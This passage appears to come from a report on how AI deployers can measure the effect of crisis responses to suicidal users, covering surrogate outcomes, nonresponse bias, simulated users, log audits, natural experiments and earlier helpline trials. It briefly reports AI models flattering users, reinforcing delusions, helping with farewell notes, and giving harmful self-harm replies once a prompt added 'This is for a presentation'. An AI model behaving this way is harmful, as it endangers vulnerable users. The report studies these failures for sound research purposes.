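A click is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. Surrogates are useful because researchers can measure them within days, but they can lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, in a hypothetical test, arm A displays a large button marked "Get help now". Arm B displays a smaller button and explains who will answer and how long the wait may be.

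| | Arm A: large button | Arm B: explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicked | 1,200 (12.0%) | 800 (8.0%) |
| Reached the crisis line | 700 (7.0%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Completed a conversation with a counsellor | 360 (3.6%) | 480 (4.8%) |

Arm A gets 50% more clicks, but arm B gets a third more conversations. Many people in arm A press the button without knowing what it does, or hang up when they hear a queue. The explanation in arm B discourages some people from clicking, but those who click are ready to talk. A team that looked only at its own product data would choose arm A, the worse version, because it would see the clicks but not the conversations.

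The mistake is hard to spot because clicks and conversations are strongly correlated within each arm, since nobody in this example talks to a counsellor without clicking first. That correlation describes differences between users, but the deployer needs to know whether a product change that raises clicks also raises conversations. Finding out requires tests that record both. If the arm with more clicks also had more conversations in several such tests, the deployer could reasonably use clicks as a substitute measure for similar changes.

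A completed conversation is also a surrogate for how the person fares later, though a closer one. Even a good counsellor's referral may not change that outcome. Gould and colleagues found no significant difference in later suicidal thoughts between callers who had received a mental health referral and those who had not (odds ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.60 to 1.35). This doesn't show that referrals are useless, because the interval is wide and counsellors may have referred the callers who needed care most, but it is a reason to follow people beyond the referral.

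### Long chats, return visits and thumbs-up

Product teams often judge a change by how long people stay, whether they come back and how they rate the replies. A crisis test should not use any of these as its primary outcome, the one result researchers choose in advance to judge the test by.

A difference in chat length between trial arms is weak evidence of which users are better off. A longer chat could mean that the user feels safe enough to talk, that nothing the assistant writes is helping, or that the user is putting off a call. A short chat might end because the person has gone to find a friend or because the reply insulted them. Return visits are also hard to interpret, because users stop coming back when they recover, go into hospital or die.

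Crisis-line research shows both the value and the limits of asking users whether they were helped. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called what is now the 988 line, on average 13 days after the call. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped "a little" or "a lot", but 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since. Callers who had been extremely likely to act on their suicidal thoughts were more likely to have them again (51.6%, against 27.9% of those not at all likely to act), but ratings of helpfulness did not vary significantly with risk. A call can get someone through a night without ending their suicidal thoughts, so these answers are compatible. But when almost everyone gives a favourable rating, researchers have little room to detect that one version of an assistant is better than another.

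The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. In the same interviews, 88.1% agreed that the call had stopped them from killing themselves at least "a little". Joiner (2007) reports an earlier study that asked an open question about what had been helpful about the call. Only 11.6% of suicidal callers in that study volunteered that it had prevented them from killing or harming themselves. The closed question encourages people to agree, while people answering the open one may leave out something true. The real share is probably between the two figures, but they are too far apart to be of much use.

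Millstein's *Predictors of caller feedback evaluations following crisis and suicide hotline calls* found that callers' evaluations two weeks after a call were significantly related to standard measures of their psychological state. Satisfaction scores therefore carry some information and should be included among the secondary results. Making them a target is risky, because an assistant can earn approval by agreeing with people, and a suicidal user might well approve of a reply that agrees their situation is hopeless. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after extra weight on thumbs-up ratings had helped to make the model flattering.

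### Measures a deployer could use

The simplest option is to ask users to rate their current wish to die from 0 to 10, once before the crisis response and again at the end of the chat. A similar question about distress or hopelessness would suit users who have not mentioned suicide.

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and three colleagues, followed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. The callers rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain at the start and end of the call, and all three fell. Over the next few weeks hopelessness and pain fell further, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of those reached had been suicidal again. Intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest independent predictor of later suicidality. That makes it a better early measure than a click, but it may predict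 which callers will struggle without showing which reply is better.

A fall in distress is weak evidence that the assistant helped unless the study has a control arm, since people tend to seek help at their worst moments and might have improved anyway. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* compared counsellors trained in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change, with counsellors who worked as usual. Visitors improved on suicidal thoughts and several other risk factors, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Anyone who had seen only the trained counsellors' results might have credited the training. Asking people about their distress also affects them, so researchers need to ask both arms the same question at the same point.

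Some users will not want to rate anything, and a deployer might prefer to have a model estimate distress from their messages. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues did this in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), using chats from Supportiv, an anonymous group-chat service that has employed all of them. A language model scored each message from 1 to 10 for several emotions, and the depression scores fell by up to 29.3% over a chat. The analysis excluded people with active suicidal thoughts because a referral interrupted their chats. It therefore can't show how the service affected the users in most danger.

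Scoring users' messages is also a problem when the replies differ between arms, because a reply influences what the user types next. If one version asks the user to name five things they can see, the user may type "lamp, chair, window", and the scoring model may rate that as calm even if the user is still distressed.

Human raters can judge change more independently. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, in which silent listeners rated the urgency of the danger on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from thoughts of suicide without a plan to a decision to die within 24 hours by an available method. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in 76%. These results are much less favourable than callers' own accounts, and they include people who got worse. In a chatbot test, clinicians could rate users' messages without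 knowing which arm each user was in, though they would have to see so little of the assistant's replies that they could not guess.

The next day, a deployer or an outside research team can ask the user what has happened since the chat. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical interview, first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, then covers thoughts of killing oneself, a method, an intention to act, a plan and actual behaviour. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a review of crisis services, found that researchers had already used items from the scale before and after crisis-line calls. The whole interview is too long for a message to an app user, but the first few questions would fit if reworded to cover the time since the chat, and they allow comparison with other research. Someone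 has to be ready to respond if the answers are alarming. Gould's interviewers reconnected callers to the crisis centre if they had current plans or serious intent to die.

The most attractive measure for a test of referral wording is the number of completed contacts that the crisis line counts. The line can give each arm its own phone number or chat link and report only totals, so the deployer never learns who called. The line and the deployer have to agree beforehand on what "completed" means, for instance that a counsellor and the user talked and neither cut the call short. The count misses people who call a different service, but random assignment should make that loss similar in both arms unless one wording leads more people to call elsewhere.

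Linking each person's crisis conversation to their medical records would show more, such as whether they later received care. One American study did this for 13,444 veterans who had called a crisis line. It was possible because the Department of Veterans Affairs keeps both sets of records, but anonymous chatbot conversations can't be linked to medical records in this way.

A test also needs measures of harm. One is the share of users who leave straight after the crisis response. This is ambiguous by itself but worrying if the same arm also has fewer completed contacts. Another measure comes from asking users whether the response made things worse. Only three of Gould's callers said it had, too few to analyse, but users of other services have been more critical. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study with suicidal young adults, found that bad experiences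 were common and that people disliked counsellors who seemed robotic or generic.

Concealment is the hardest harm to detect in product data, because a user who mentions suicide, gets an unwelcome reply and never mentions it again looks like someone who has recovered. Crisis lines have a similar problem. Joiner reports that among callers whom centres had classed as non-suicidal, 6.5% of those followed up had been having suicidal thoughts when they called.

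A crisis response can make users mention suicide to the assistant less often without reducing their suicidal thoughts. Suppose that in the week after a test, 10% of users in arm A mention suicide to the assistant again, compared with 6% in arm B. If an independent survey finds suicidal thoughts in 40% of both groups, the more likely explanation is that arm B taught users to keep quiet. A deployer can detect this only by having someone else ask users about suicidal thoughts, including whether they had any that they chose not to tell the assistant.

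### The people who do not answer

Measures that depend on users replying miss those who don't. In Gould's study, counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission, and 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of them at random and interviewed 437, as some were ineligible, declined or could not be reached. Counsellors did not approach anyone who needed emergency services, so the study excluded the callers in most danger. In the 2007 study, 380 of the 1,085 suicidal callers took part in the follow-up. The Quebec study had follow-up data for only 8.7% of its sample.

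The nearest precedent for contacting people online is also discouraging. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers sent direct messages to 12,486 Chinese social media users whose comments suggested suicidal thoughts. About a third completed an assessment, and 1,403 of the responses were usable.

People at the highest risk have particular reasons not to answer follow-up questions. Some are in hospital, and a few may be dead. Others are exhausted or ashamed, or fear that an honest answer will bring the police. In the Chinese hotline study *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, researchers could not reach 344 of 2,000 callers over the following year, and these callers were more likely to have reported high suicide intent at the start. But Hoffberg and colleagues describe an American study in which callers who took part in follow-up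 had been more overwhelmed than those who didn't. A deployer therefore can't assume it knows which way missing answers bias its results.

This kind of selection may explain why people rate crisis lines so differently from one study to another. Almost all of Gould's interviewees thought the call had helped. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* recruited people through a study of a different tool, and the 25 who had ever called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average. That group is very small and may have been unusually hard to help, but it could include people who had hung up in anger. A counsellor who invites callers to an interview at the end of the call cannot reach them.

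Missing survey answers distort the comparison most when the two arms lose different kinds of people. For example, a trial might have 1,000 users in each arm, with 400 in arm A and 450 in arm B still having suicidal thoughts the next day. In both arms, half of the people who feel better answer the survey. Among those who are still suicidal, half answer in arm A, but only a fifth do in arm B, because its reply left them feeling dismissed. The survey then finds suicidal thoughts in 200 of 500 respondents in arm A (40%) and 90 of 365 in arm B (25%), so arm B looks much better even though more of its users were still suicidal.

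Intention-to-treat analysis cannot fix the problem of missing answers, because it needs an outcome for every person assigned. The researchers can at least notice that 50% answered in arm A and 36.5% in arm B, and calculate how far the missing answers could move the result. If every missing person in arm B were well, 9% of that arm would be suicidal. If every one were suicidal, the figure would be 72.5%. The range for arm A is 20% to 70%. With ranges this wide, the survey cannot show which arm did better. A more useful remedy is to choose a random sample of the people who did not answer and try much harder to reach them, by phone or with payment, in both arms equally.

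Because so much depends on who replies to follow-up, a deployer should, where possible, choose a primary outcome that can be counted for nearly every user. In a test of two referral wordings, that would be completed contacts with the crisis line. A test of what the assistant does after a user refuses a referral has to ask about later suicidal thoughts instead, because the better response may help people who never call. Most of that test's budget should go to finding the people who have stopped answering.

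## How much can be learned without assigning users to different responses?

A deployer can collect most of these measures without randomizing anyone. It can also test its crisis response on simulated users, who can't be harmed, or study conversations that real users have already had. Each alternative relies on an assumption instead of random assignment, and some of these assumptions are much more likely to hold than others.

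### Simulated users

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published tests of 77 model variants from eight developers. Language models simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges graded the assistants on 14 behaviours that clinical experts helped define.

Transluce wanted its simulated users to write like real ones, so it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, the two companies scanned chats from a set period and shared anonymized patterns, but not the conversations. This protected users' privacy, but Transluce had to rely on the companies' summaries of how distressed people write.

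The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can test the same simulated user with every version of an assistant, which never happens with real users. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, although some still helped with farewell notes, or with fiction about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves. The recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

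Simulation also lets researchers study pairings of users and assistants that would be indefensible with real people. For *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran 23,400 conversations between language models, with some of the simulated users in serious distress. One assistant had instructions to go along with the user and not to redirect them to human or professional support. The researchers write that they could not have put a distressed person in front of such an assistant, and used simulation because it exposed no one to it.

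Yan and colleagues were studying how often users treat an assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thinks. The sycophantic instructions raised this by only about one percentage point, but they warn against taking the small effect as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe for people. One reason for caution is that their results depended heavily on which model played the user. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the measure by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the part and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. They also cite a study that ran the same kind of experiment on both simulated users and people, and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. If that holds for crisis conversations, a simulation will underestimate the difference between two responses, which is what a deployer wants to measure.

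Simulated users are also too much alike. Real people with equally severe depression have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and lose interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared questionnaire answers from 17 models playing patients with answers from real people who had the same total scores, and found that the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. In interviews, at least 97.5% of the simulated patients given only a severity level seemed to have all eight depression symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same scores. On such patients, a program that recognises symptoms scores no better than one that marks every symptom as present.

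The same problem could make a deployer's detection software look better than it is. Someone who is planning suicide but still sleeps, works and jokes as usual would rarely appear among these simulated users. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews, so the problem can be partly fixed.

Human judges have found simulated patients fairly realistic. Participants in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) praised the realism of the journals that simulated patients wrote between therapy sessions, and of the bad outcomes that followed some sessions. In the VERA-MH validation by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians found the simulated users' way of writing "somewhat realistic", and 71.6% of their risk ratings matched the level the designers had intended. But these judgements are about whether a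 transcript is believable, and a believable transcript may still be a poor guide to what a real person would do after reading the reply.

The designers of a simulation often have to decide how users fare after the assistant responds. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), simulated users had a crisis after 30 sessions with an assistant, and the researchers then moved them towards recovery with preset probabilities. This is a sensible way to test whether an assistant accepts a user's unsupported claim to be fine. It can't show whether the assistant helps anyone recover, because the researchers chose the recovery rates. Using a language model to generate the outcomes wouldn't solve this problem, because they would still be guesses.

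### Reading real conversations

Logs at least contain what real users wrote. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, using data from people who had opted in. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The audit had three steps:

1. A language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal or self-harm content.
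2. The researchers set aside the 456 in which Ash's safety classifier had already detected the risk.
3. Clinical psychologists read the rest and found 80 with real risk content. In 77 of these, Ash's own reply had given crisis resources.

The three misses all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. They made up 0.015% of all the conversations and 0.38% of those flagged.

Ash did much worse on published test sets. It gave harmful replies to 0.4% of one set of prompts about self-harm and suicide, and to 10% when a follow-up message included the line "This is for a presentation". On another set it answered 11.27% of questions about suicide directly, which the researchers treat as a bad sign. They conclude that test sets may misjudge how a system performs in real use.

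They are probably right, but their figures make the gap look larger than it is. The tests ran Ash's conversational model without the classifier that backs it up in the app. Every prompt in those sets concerned a dangerous subject, whereas most real conversations did not. The 11.27% is also hardly a failure rate, because almost all the direct answers were to questions clinicians had rated medium risk or lower. One question in that group asks for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer would be welcome.

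The deployment figure has problems too. Psychologists read only the conversations that the language model had flagged, so there were at least three misses, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge. They also changed the rule for sending conversations to the psychologists. In the first 10,000 conversations, the model had to raise an alarm in only one of four readings, but in the second 10,000 it had to do so in three. All three misses were in the first batch, but this may be only because the stricter rule kept some in the second from reaching the psychologists.

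The audit's best evidence comes from individual conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours, which few people writing test prompts would have thought of. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed the signs, but Ash recognised them and gave crisis resources.

In one of the three misses, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a helpline number, and the user afterwards wrote that the urge "went away". An audit of protocol compliance has to count that conversation as a failure, although the user thought it had helped. Neither the comment nor the audit can show whether Ash was right to omit the number, because one comment is too little evidence and the audit did not measure what happened to users. The audit also did not count false alarms.

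Even the number of relevant conversations depends on the auditor's definitions. The medical information service epocrates describes an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% concerned mental health when the definition required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content counted. Two companies using different definitions could therefore publish very different failure rates for the same behaviour.

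A deployer can't learn what a crisis banner does simply by comparing users in its logs who saw the banner with users who didn't. The banner appears to people who seem to be in danger, so those who see it will almost certainly fare worse than those who don't. To learn the banner's effect, researchers need a situation in which something unrelated to users' condition decided who saw it.

### Before and after a release

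A product release is the most common natural experiment in this setting. In an interrupted time series, researchers track an outcome at regular intervals and check whether it departs from its earlier trend when the product changes.

In an invented example, the share of flagged users who contact a helpline rises steadily from 10% to 12% over the 20 weeks before a release. Ten weeks after the release, it is 14%. The share has risen 2 points since the release, but the earlier trend alone would have raised it by 1 point, so the estimated effect of the release is 1 point.

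The estimate assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. But AI companies often make more than one change at once, as OpenAI did in autumn 2025 when it combined a model update with several other safety changes. Events outside the company, such as a celebrity's suicide, the exam season or a helpline's advertising campaign, could also move the figure in the same weeks.

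A change in detection software can even reverse the result. In another invented case, the old software flags 1,000 users, and 100 of them (10%) contact a helpline. A new release is more sensitive, so it flags the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 in milder distress. In the first group, 100 people still contact a helpline, and in the second, 40 do. The rate has fallen to 7%, although more people are getting help and nobody is worse off. An analyst can avoid this problem by also running the old software on the new conversations and comparing only the users it flags.

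Companies often release a change in some places before others, which provides a comparison group. Difference-in-differences uses the places still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the change. These figures for the share of flagged users who contact help are also invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that got the new response | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
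| Countries that kept the old response | 11% | 12% | +1 point |

Contact rose by 1 point even where the response stayed the same, so the method attributes the other 2 points to the change. The groups can start at different levels, but they need to have been on parallel paths, meaning that without the new response, contact in the first group would also have risen by 1 point.

An analyst can check whether outcomes in the two groups moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven. The assumption fails if the launch order depends on something that affects the outcome. For example, a company might reasonably launch first where helplines have just hired more staff, and some of the 2 points would then come from shorter queues. With only one country in each group, a local news story could explain the whole difference, even if each country had a million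 users.

OpenAI's gradual launch of its teen mode might have suited this method if the company had recorded when each user got the safeguards and what happened to that user afterward.

### On either side of a risk score

Detection software often gives each user a risk score, and the crisis response appears only if the score is above a cut-off. Regression discontinuity compares users just below the cut-off with users just above it.

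Suppose a banner appears when a user's risk score reaches 80 out of 100, and 10% of users who score just below 80 contact a helpline, compared with 13% of those who score just above. Someone at 79 is in nearly the same danger as someone at 80, so the banner is the likely cause of a 3-point jump exactly at the cut-off. Analysts usually also fit a trend on each side of the cut-off so that they don't mistake a gradual rise in contact with risk for a jump.

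This method works only if users can't choose which side of the cut-off they fall on, which is fairly safe to assume because they don't see their scores. It also requires that nothing else changes at the cut-off, which is more doubtful. When Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner and also puts the model into a more closely monitored mode for up to five turns. A jump in outcomes at that point would reflect the combined effect of the banner and the monitored mode.

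Another complication is that scores change as people write. A user at 79 may send one more message, reach 85 and get the banner. If half of the users who first score just below the cut-off later see it, the 3-point jump is the difference between a group in which everyone sees the banner and one in which half do. The effect would be nearer 6 points for users who see the banner only if their first score reaches the cut-off. The analyst has to sort people by their first score, before any banner appears, because the banner may affect what they write next.

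The result applies only to borderline users. Someone who has described a plan might score 99, and everyone with that score sees the banner, so there is no one to compare them with. A deployer can learn a lot from this design about whether to lower the cut-off from 80 to 75, but very little about how to answer the people in greatest danger.

### Imitating a trial with old records

In target trial emulation, researchers first design the randomized trial they would run if they could. They write down who could join, which responses they would compare, when follow-up would start and what they would measure. Then they apply those rules to existing records as closely as possible.

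An imagined trial could test whether an assistant should ask why a user has refused a referral, enrolling users at their first refusal. To emulate it, researchers find those refusals in the logs, group users by what the assistant wrote next, and count how many in each group contacted a helpline within a week.

The emulation fixes the starting point and keeps every user in the group that matches the first reply they got, as intention-to-treat analysis does in a real trial. This prevents the common mistake of comparing users who completed a five-message exchange about barriers with everybody else. In that comparison, people who closed the app after two messages would fall into the second group, so the exchange would look good even if it did nothing.

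It is hard to account for why some users got one reply and others got another. Chat logs have an advantage over medical records here, because a deployer can store all the text and settings a language model receives. The model's reply depends only on these and a random element in how it picks words. A doctor may choose a treatment because of a look on the patient's face that no record contains. If two users had sent exactly the same conversation under the same settings, any difference between their replies would be due to chance.

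No two conversations are the same, so the analyst has to judge which ones are similar enough to compare. An assistant might ask about barriers mainly when a user sounds willing to talk, and such a user might be more likely to seek help anyway. Emulation makes this problem easier to see but does not remove it. The problem is worse when users choose what they see, because their reasons may not be in the data.

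### A warning from search data

A study of internet searches shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. In *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (2022), Jacobson and colleagues followed 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to an online mental health questionnaire. Pairs of raters recorded what each website offered, including referrals to crisis services, digital treatment and in-person care. The researchers looked at what people searched for afterwards.

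People who used tools with a referral to in-person care later searched for ways to end their lives at a rate about 73% higher than the others (hazard ratio 1.727, p = 0.007). This would be alarming for any deployer whose assistant recommends seeing a therapist if the referrals caused the increase.

The referral could be harmful. Someone who works up the courage to take a questionnaire may lose hope on learning that help means an appointment they can't afford. But confounding could also produce the whole difference. People in severe distress may type different words into a search engine and so be offered different websites. They may also prefer a hospital's questionnaire to a magazine's quiz, and a hospital is more likely to recommend care in person.

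Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of severely distressed people later search for suicide methods, compared with 1% of people in mild distress, and that the referral has no effect on either group. If half the visitors to websites with a referral are severely distressed, 2.5% of all visitors to those websites will search for methods. If only 15% of visitors to the other websites are severely distressed, 1.45% will. The difference in distress alone would make the first rate about 1.7 times the second, almost exactly the ratio in the study.

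Researchers can adjust for what people searched for earlier, but many people never type how bad they feel. The result could also be due to chance. The study covered six kinds of later search and at least five website features, or at least 30 possible pairs. In 30 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. A search for methods is also a surrogate outcome, though more worrying than a click.

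Jacobson and colleagues concluded that referrals to in-person treatment "could" put people at greater risk, and they called for large randomized trials. That was the right response, because removing the referrals might cut people off from care if the result was wrong, while keeping them might drive some people towards suicide if it was right. Randomly assigning which visitors see the referral would remove the confounding.

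Such a trial would expose some people to a response that might harm them. One attraction of natural experiments is that the researcher exposes nobody to this risk, because the deployer already has. Everyone who used the assistant after the release, and everyone in the countries that got the new response first, received a response whose effect was unknown. Users just below the cut-off got no banner because of where somebody had chosen to set it. If the new response makes people worse, it harms them as much as it would in a trial, and an analyst who studies the records a year later is too late to prevent that.

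## What have crisis lines, search engines and social platforms already tested?

Researchers and companies have already run randomized tests on people in crisis, some of them decades ago. Those tests compared fixed messages, web pages, letters or human counsellors, so they don't directly show how an AI assistant should respond. They are still the best guide to what a test of AI responses can detect and how it can go wrong.

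### The Koko trial

The closest precedent is a trial on Koko, an app where people post about something stressful and other users reply with a more hopeful way of looking at it. Koko ran inside messaging services such as Facebook Messenger and involved no clinicians. The average age in a 2017 survey of its users was 18. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a barrier reduction intervention would lead more people in crisis to use the services that Koko recommended. Morris co-founded Koko.

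Koko assigned people to arms before it knew who would need help, under its general terms and conditions. Its A/B testing tool, normally used for things like the colour scheme, split all 39,450 people who signed up between 10 August and 20 September 2017 into two groups as they created their accounts. Both groups used the same app until someone wrote a post that suggested a risk of serious physical harm. Koko used a classifier for the clear cases and three human moderators for the rest. This process identified 775 of the 19,612 people in one group and 805 of the 19,838 in the other, about 4% of each, as one would expect from random assignment.

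All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis resources suited to their country and problem. Those in the control arm then went back to the app. In the other arm, a bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and the bot did not delay them further.

The rest saw a menu of reasons for not using the resources, which the researchers had compiled from earlier users' answers. More than half (53.1%) chose "I just want to chat", 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense. Each choice led to a short reply. Those who did not want the police called, for example, read that fewer than 1% of cases lead to an emergency visit.

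Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the resources. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered.

| People counted | Barrier reduction arm | Control arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who answered the follow-up | 159 of 325 (48.9%) | 130 of 327 (39.8%) | 1.23 |
| Everyone in crisis, with no answer counted as no use | 159 of 775 (20.51%) | 130 of 805 (16.14%) | 1.27 |

The first ratio has a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.46, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large. For the second, intention-to-treat comparison, the paper reports a ratio of 1.20, but 20.51 divided by 16.14 is 1.27. The paper also reports that about 23 people would have to receive the intervention for one more person to use a resource, which agrees with the percentages. The 1.20 is therefore probably a slip that understates the effect.

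A bigger problem is that 928 people never answered. Counting them all as non-users is a guess, and they were somewhat more likely to be at high risk than those who replied (50.6% against 45.8%). Jaroszewski and colleagues also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result. But that method can correct only for recorded differences, and Koko did not collect age or sex.

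The answers may also be unreliable. About a third of the 1,580 told the bot they were not in crisis, either because the classifier had misread them or because they had posted about someone else. But at follow-up, 40.7% of those who said they had been misread reported using a crisis resource, as did 47.8% of those who had posted about someone else. These rates are about as high as everybody else's. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had denied a real crisis, perhaps because they were afraid of the police. It seems just as possible that "try" was too vague a word, and that people who had opened a web page and closed it answered yes. For about two in five of those who reported using a resource, the researchers did not know which one. The trial had no records from the crisis lines, which could have settled this.

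It is also unclear which part of the intervention worked, because the bot asked only the barrier reduction arm how likely they were to use the resources. In that arm, 69.0% of the "very likely" users and 43.3% of the others later reported using one. If the control arm had the same share of "very likely" users, and 69.0% of them also used a resource, then about 32% of its other users must have done so for the whole arm to reach 39.8%. On those assumptions, the replies to people's barriers would have raised use among the others from about 32% to 43%, or by less if the question itself prompted some people to seek help. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend asking both arms the question in future.

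The trial is good evidence that a brief automated exchange can increase how many people report using crisis resources within a day. It did not measure whether those people felt better or were safer.

### The Dutch helpline's test

A Dutch trial was based on Koko's idea but recorded what people did. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline. Around 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues enrolled visitors who scored as severe, consented and did not already expect to contact the helpline (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 2024).

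The website asked all 1,222 participants why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The most common reason was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", although every participant had scored as severe. The website then gave 612 participants its usual general advice. The other 610 received advice that addressed the reason they had chosen and quoted counsellors and someone who had sought help.

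At the end, participants could press "exit" or "helpline". Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given tailored advice pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of those given general advice (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). But those given tailored advice rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline later slightly higher, at 2.78 on a five-point scale against 2.55, and were slightly more satisfied with the self-test.

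More people dropped out of the tailored arm (39.5%) than the control arm (34.2%), possibly because the tailored page was longer. If nobody who dropped out pressed "helpline", the rates of pressing it fall to 20.0% and 23.5%, respectively. Van der Burgt and colleagues also estimated the missing results and again found no benefit, so dropout probably doesn't explain why the trial found none.

Unlike Koko, the Dutch trial asked both arms about their barriers, so it tested only the tailored answer, whereas Koko tested the questions and the answers together. If being asked accounts for most of the effect, both results make sense. This might also be why about a third of participants in each Dutch arm pressed "helpline", when fewer than 10% of ordinary visitors go on to the contact page. But people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, and the choice between two buttons may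 have been harder to ignore than a link.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. A Dutch participant who closed the page and phoned the next morning counted as a failure, while a Koko user who misremembered or wanted to please the bot counted as a success. The Dutch trial is better evidence on what people do immediately, but neither study is good evidence on what they do later. The Dutch result is a good reason to test barrier reduction before giving it to every user, which someone who had read only the Koko paper might want to do at once.

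Two of the Koko researchers later helped adapt the intervention for repeated use, as described in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. For two weeks, 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones, and the tool appeared whenever someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. The study had no control arm, and many of the ratings that triggered the tool may have been too low to warrant a crisis call.

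### Adverts beside a search

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes adverts that the researchers paid to show to people searching for terms related to suicide. Their first campaign ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Google showed the advert 16,505 times, 664 people clicked on it, and the landing page led to 101 calls to the national hotline at $13.57 each. The campaign had no control arm, so some of those people might have called anyway. Google also shows its own hotline banner for many such searches, and the researchers could not tell when it had appeared.

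The randomized part was a second campaign, in Australia in March 2022. Google's A/B tool was supposed to send half the people who clicked the advert to a general support page and half to a page designed for their age group, so the test did not compare the advert with no advert. The researchers counted a visit as successful if the person pressed a "get help" button, downloaded a file, clicked a link to call a service or stayed for more than two minutes, which means that reading the page for long enough counted the same as trying to phone for help.

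The general page did better among people who had searched for things like loneliness or debt without mentioning suicide (23.9% against 20.3%). The pages did not clearly differ among people who had searched for suicide directly or for help with suicidal thoughts. The results were surprising because people with experience of suicidal thoughts had helped to design the pages, and age groups had expressed clearly different preferences.

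There is reason to doubt the comparison, though. The clicks in the paper's results add up to 2,838 for the general page and 3,392 for the tailored ones. If the tool had assigned each person with equal probability, chance would produce a gap that large far less than once in a billion trials. The paper also reports different numbers of advert showings for the two arms, although the tool was meant to assign people only after they clicked. Engineers who run A/B tests call an unexpectedly uneven split a sample ratio mismatch, and they usually distrust the results until they find the cause. Something other than chance may have influenced who saw which page, in which case the two groups of visitors may also have differed. The researchers registered the trial only afterwards, and the journal's editor warned readers to be careful with claims about its effectiveness.

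Every deployer must decide whether to use the word "suicide". Onie (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, later compared the March adverts, which avoided the word, with a second set, run in August, that used it. Among people searching for terms like loneliness, the click rate was 5.11% without the word and 2.77% with it. Among people searching for help with suicidal thoughts, it was 6.33% without the word and 8.85% with it. The two sets ran months apart without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed. But a general change between March and August would not easily explain why one rate fell while the other rose. If the pattern is real, a test that reported only the average effect of a wording could miss that it encouraged some users to click and put off others.

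### Social platforms

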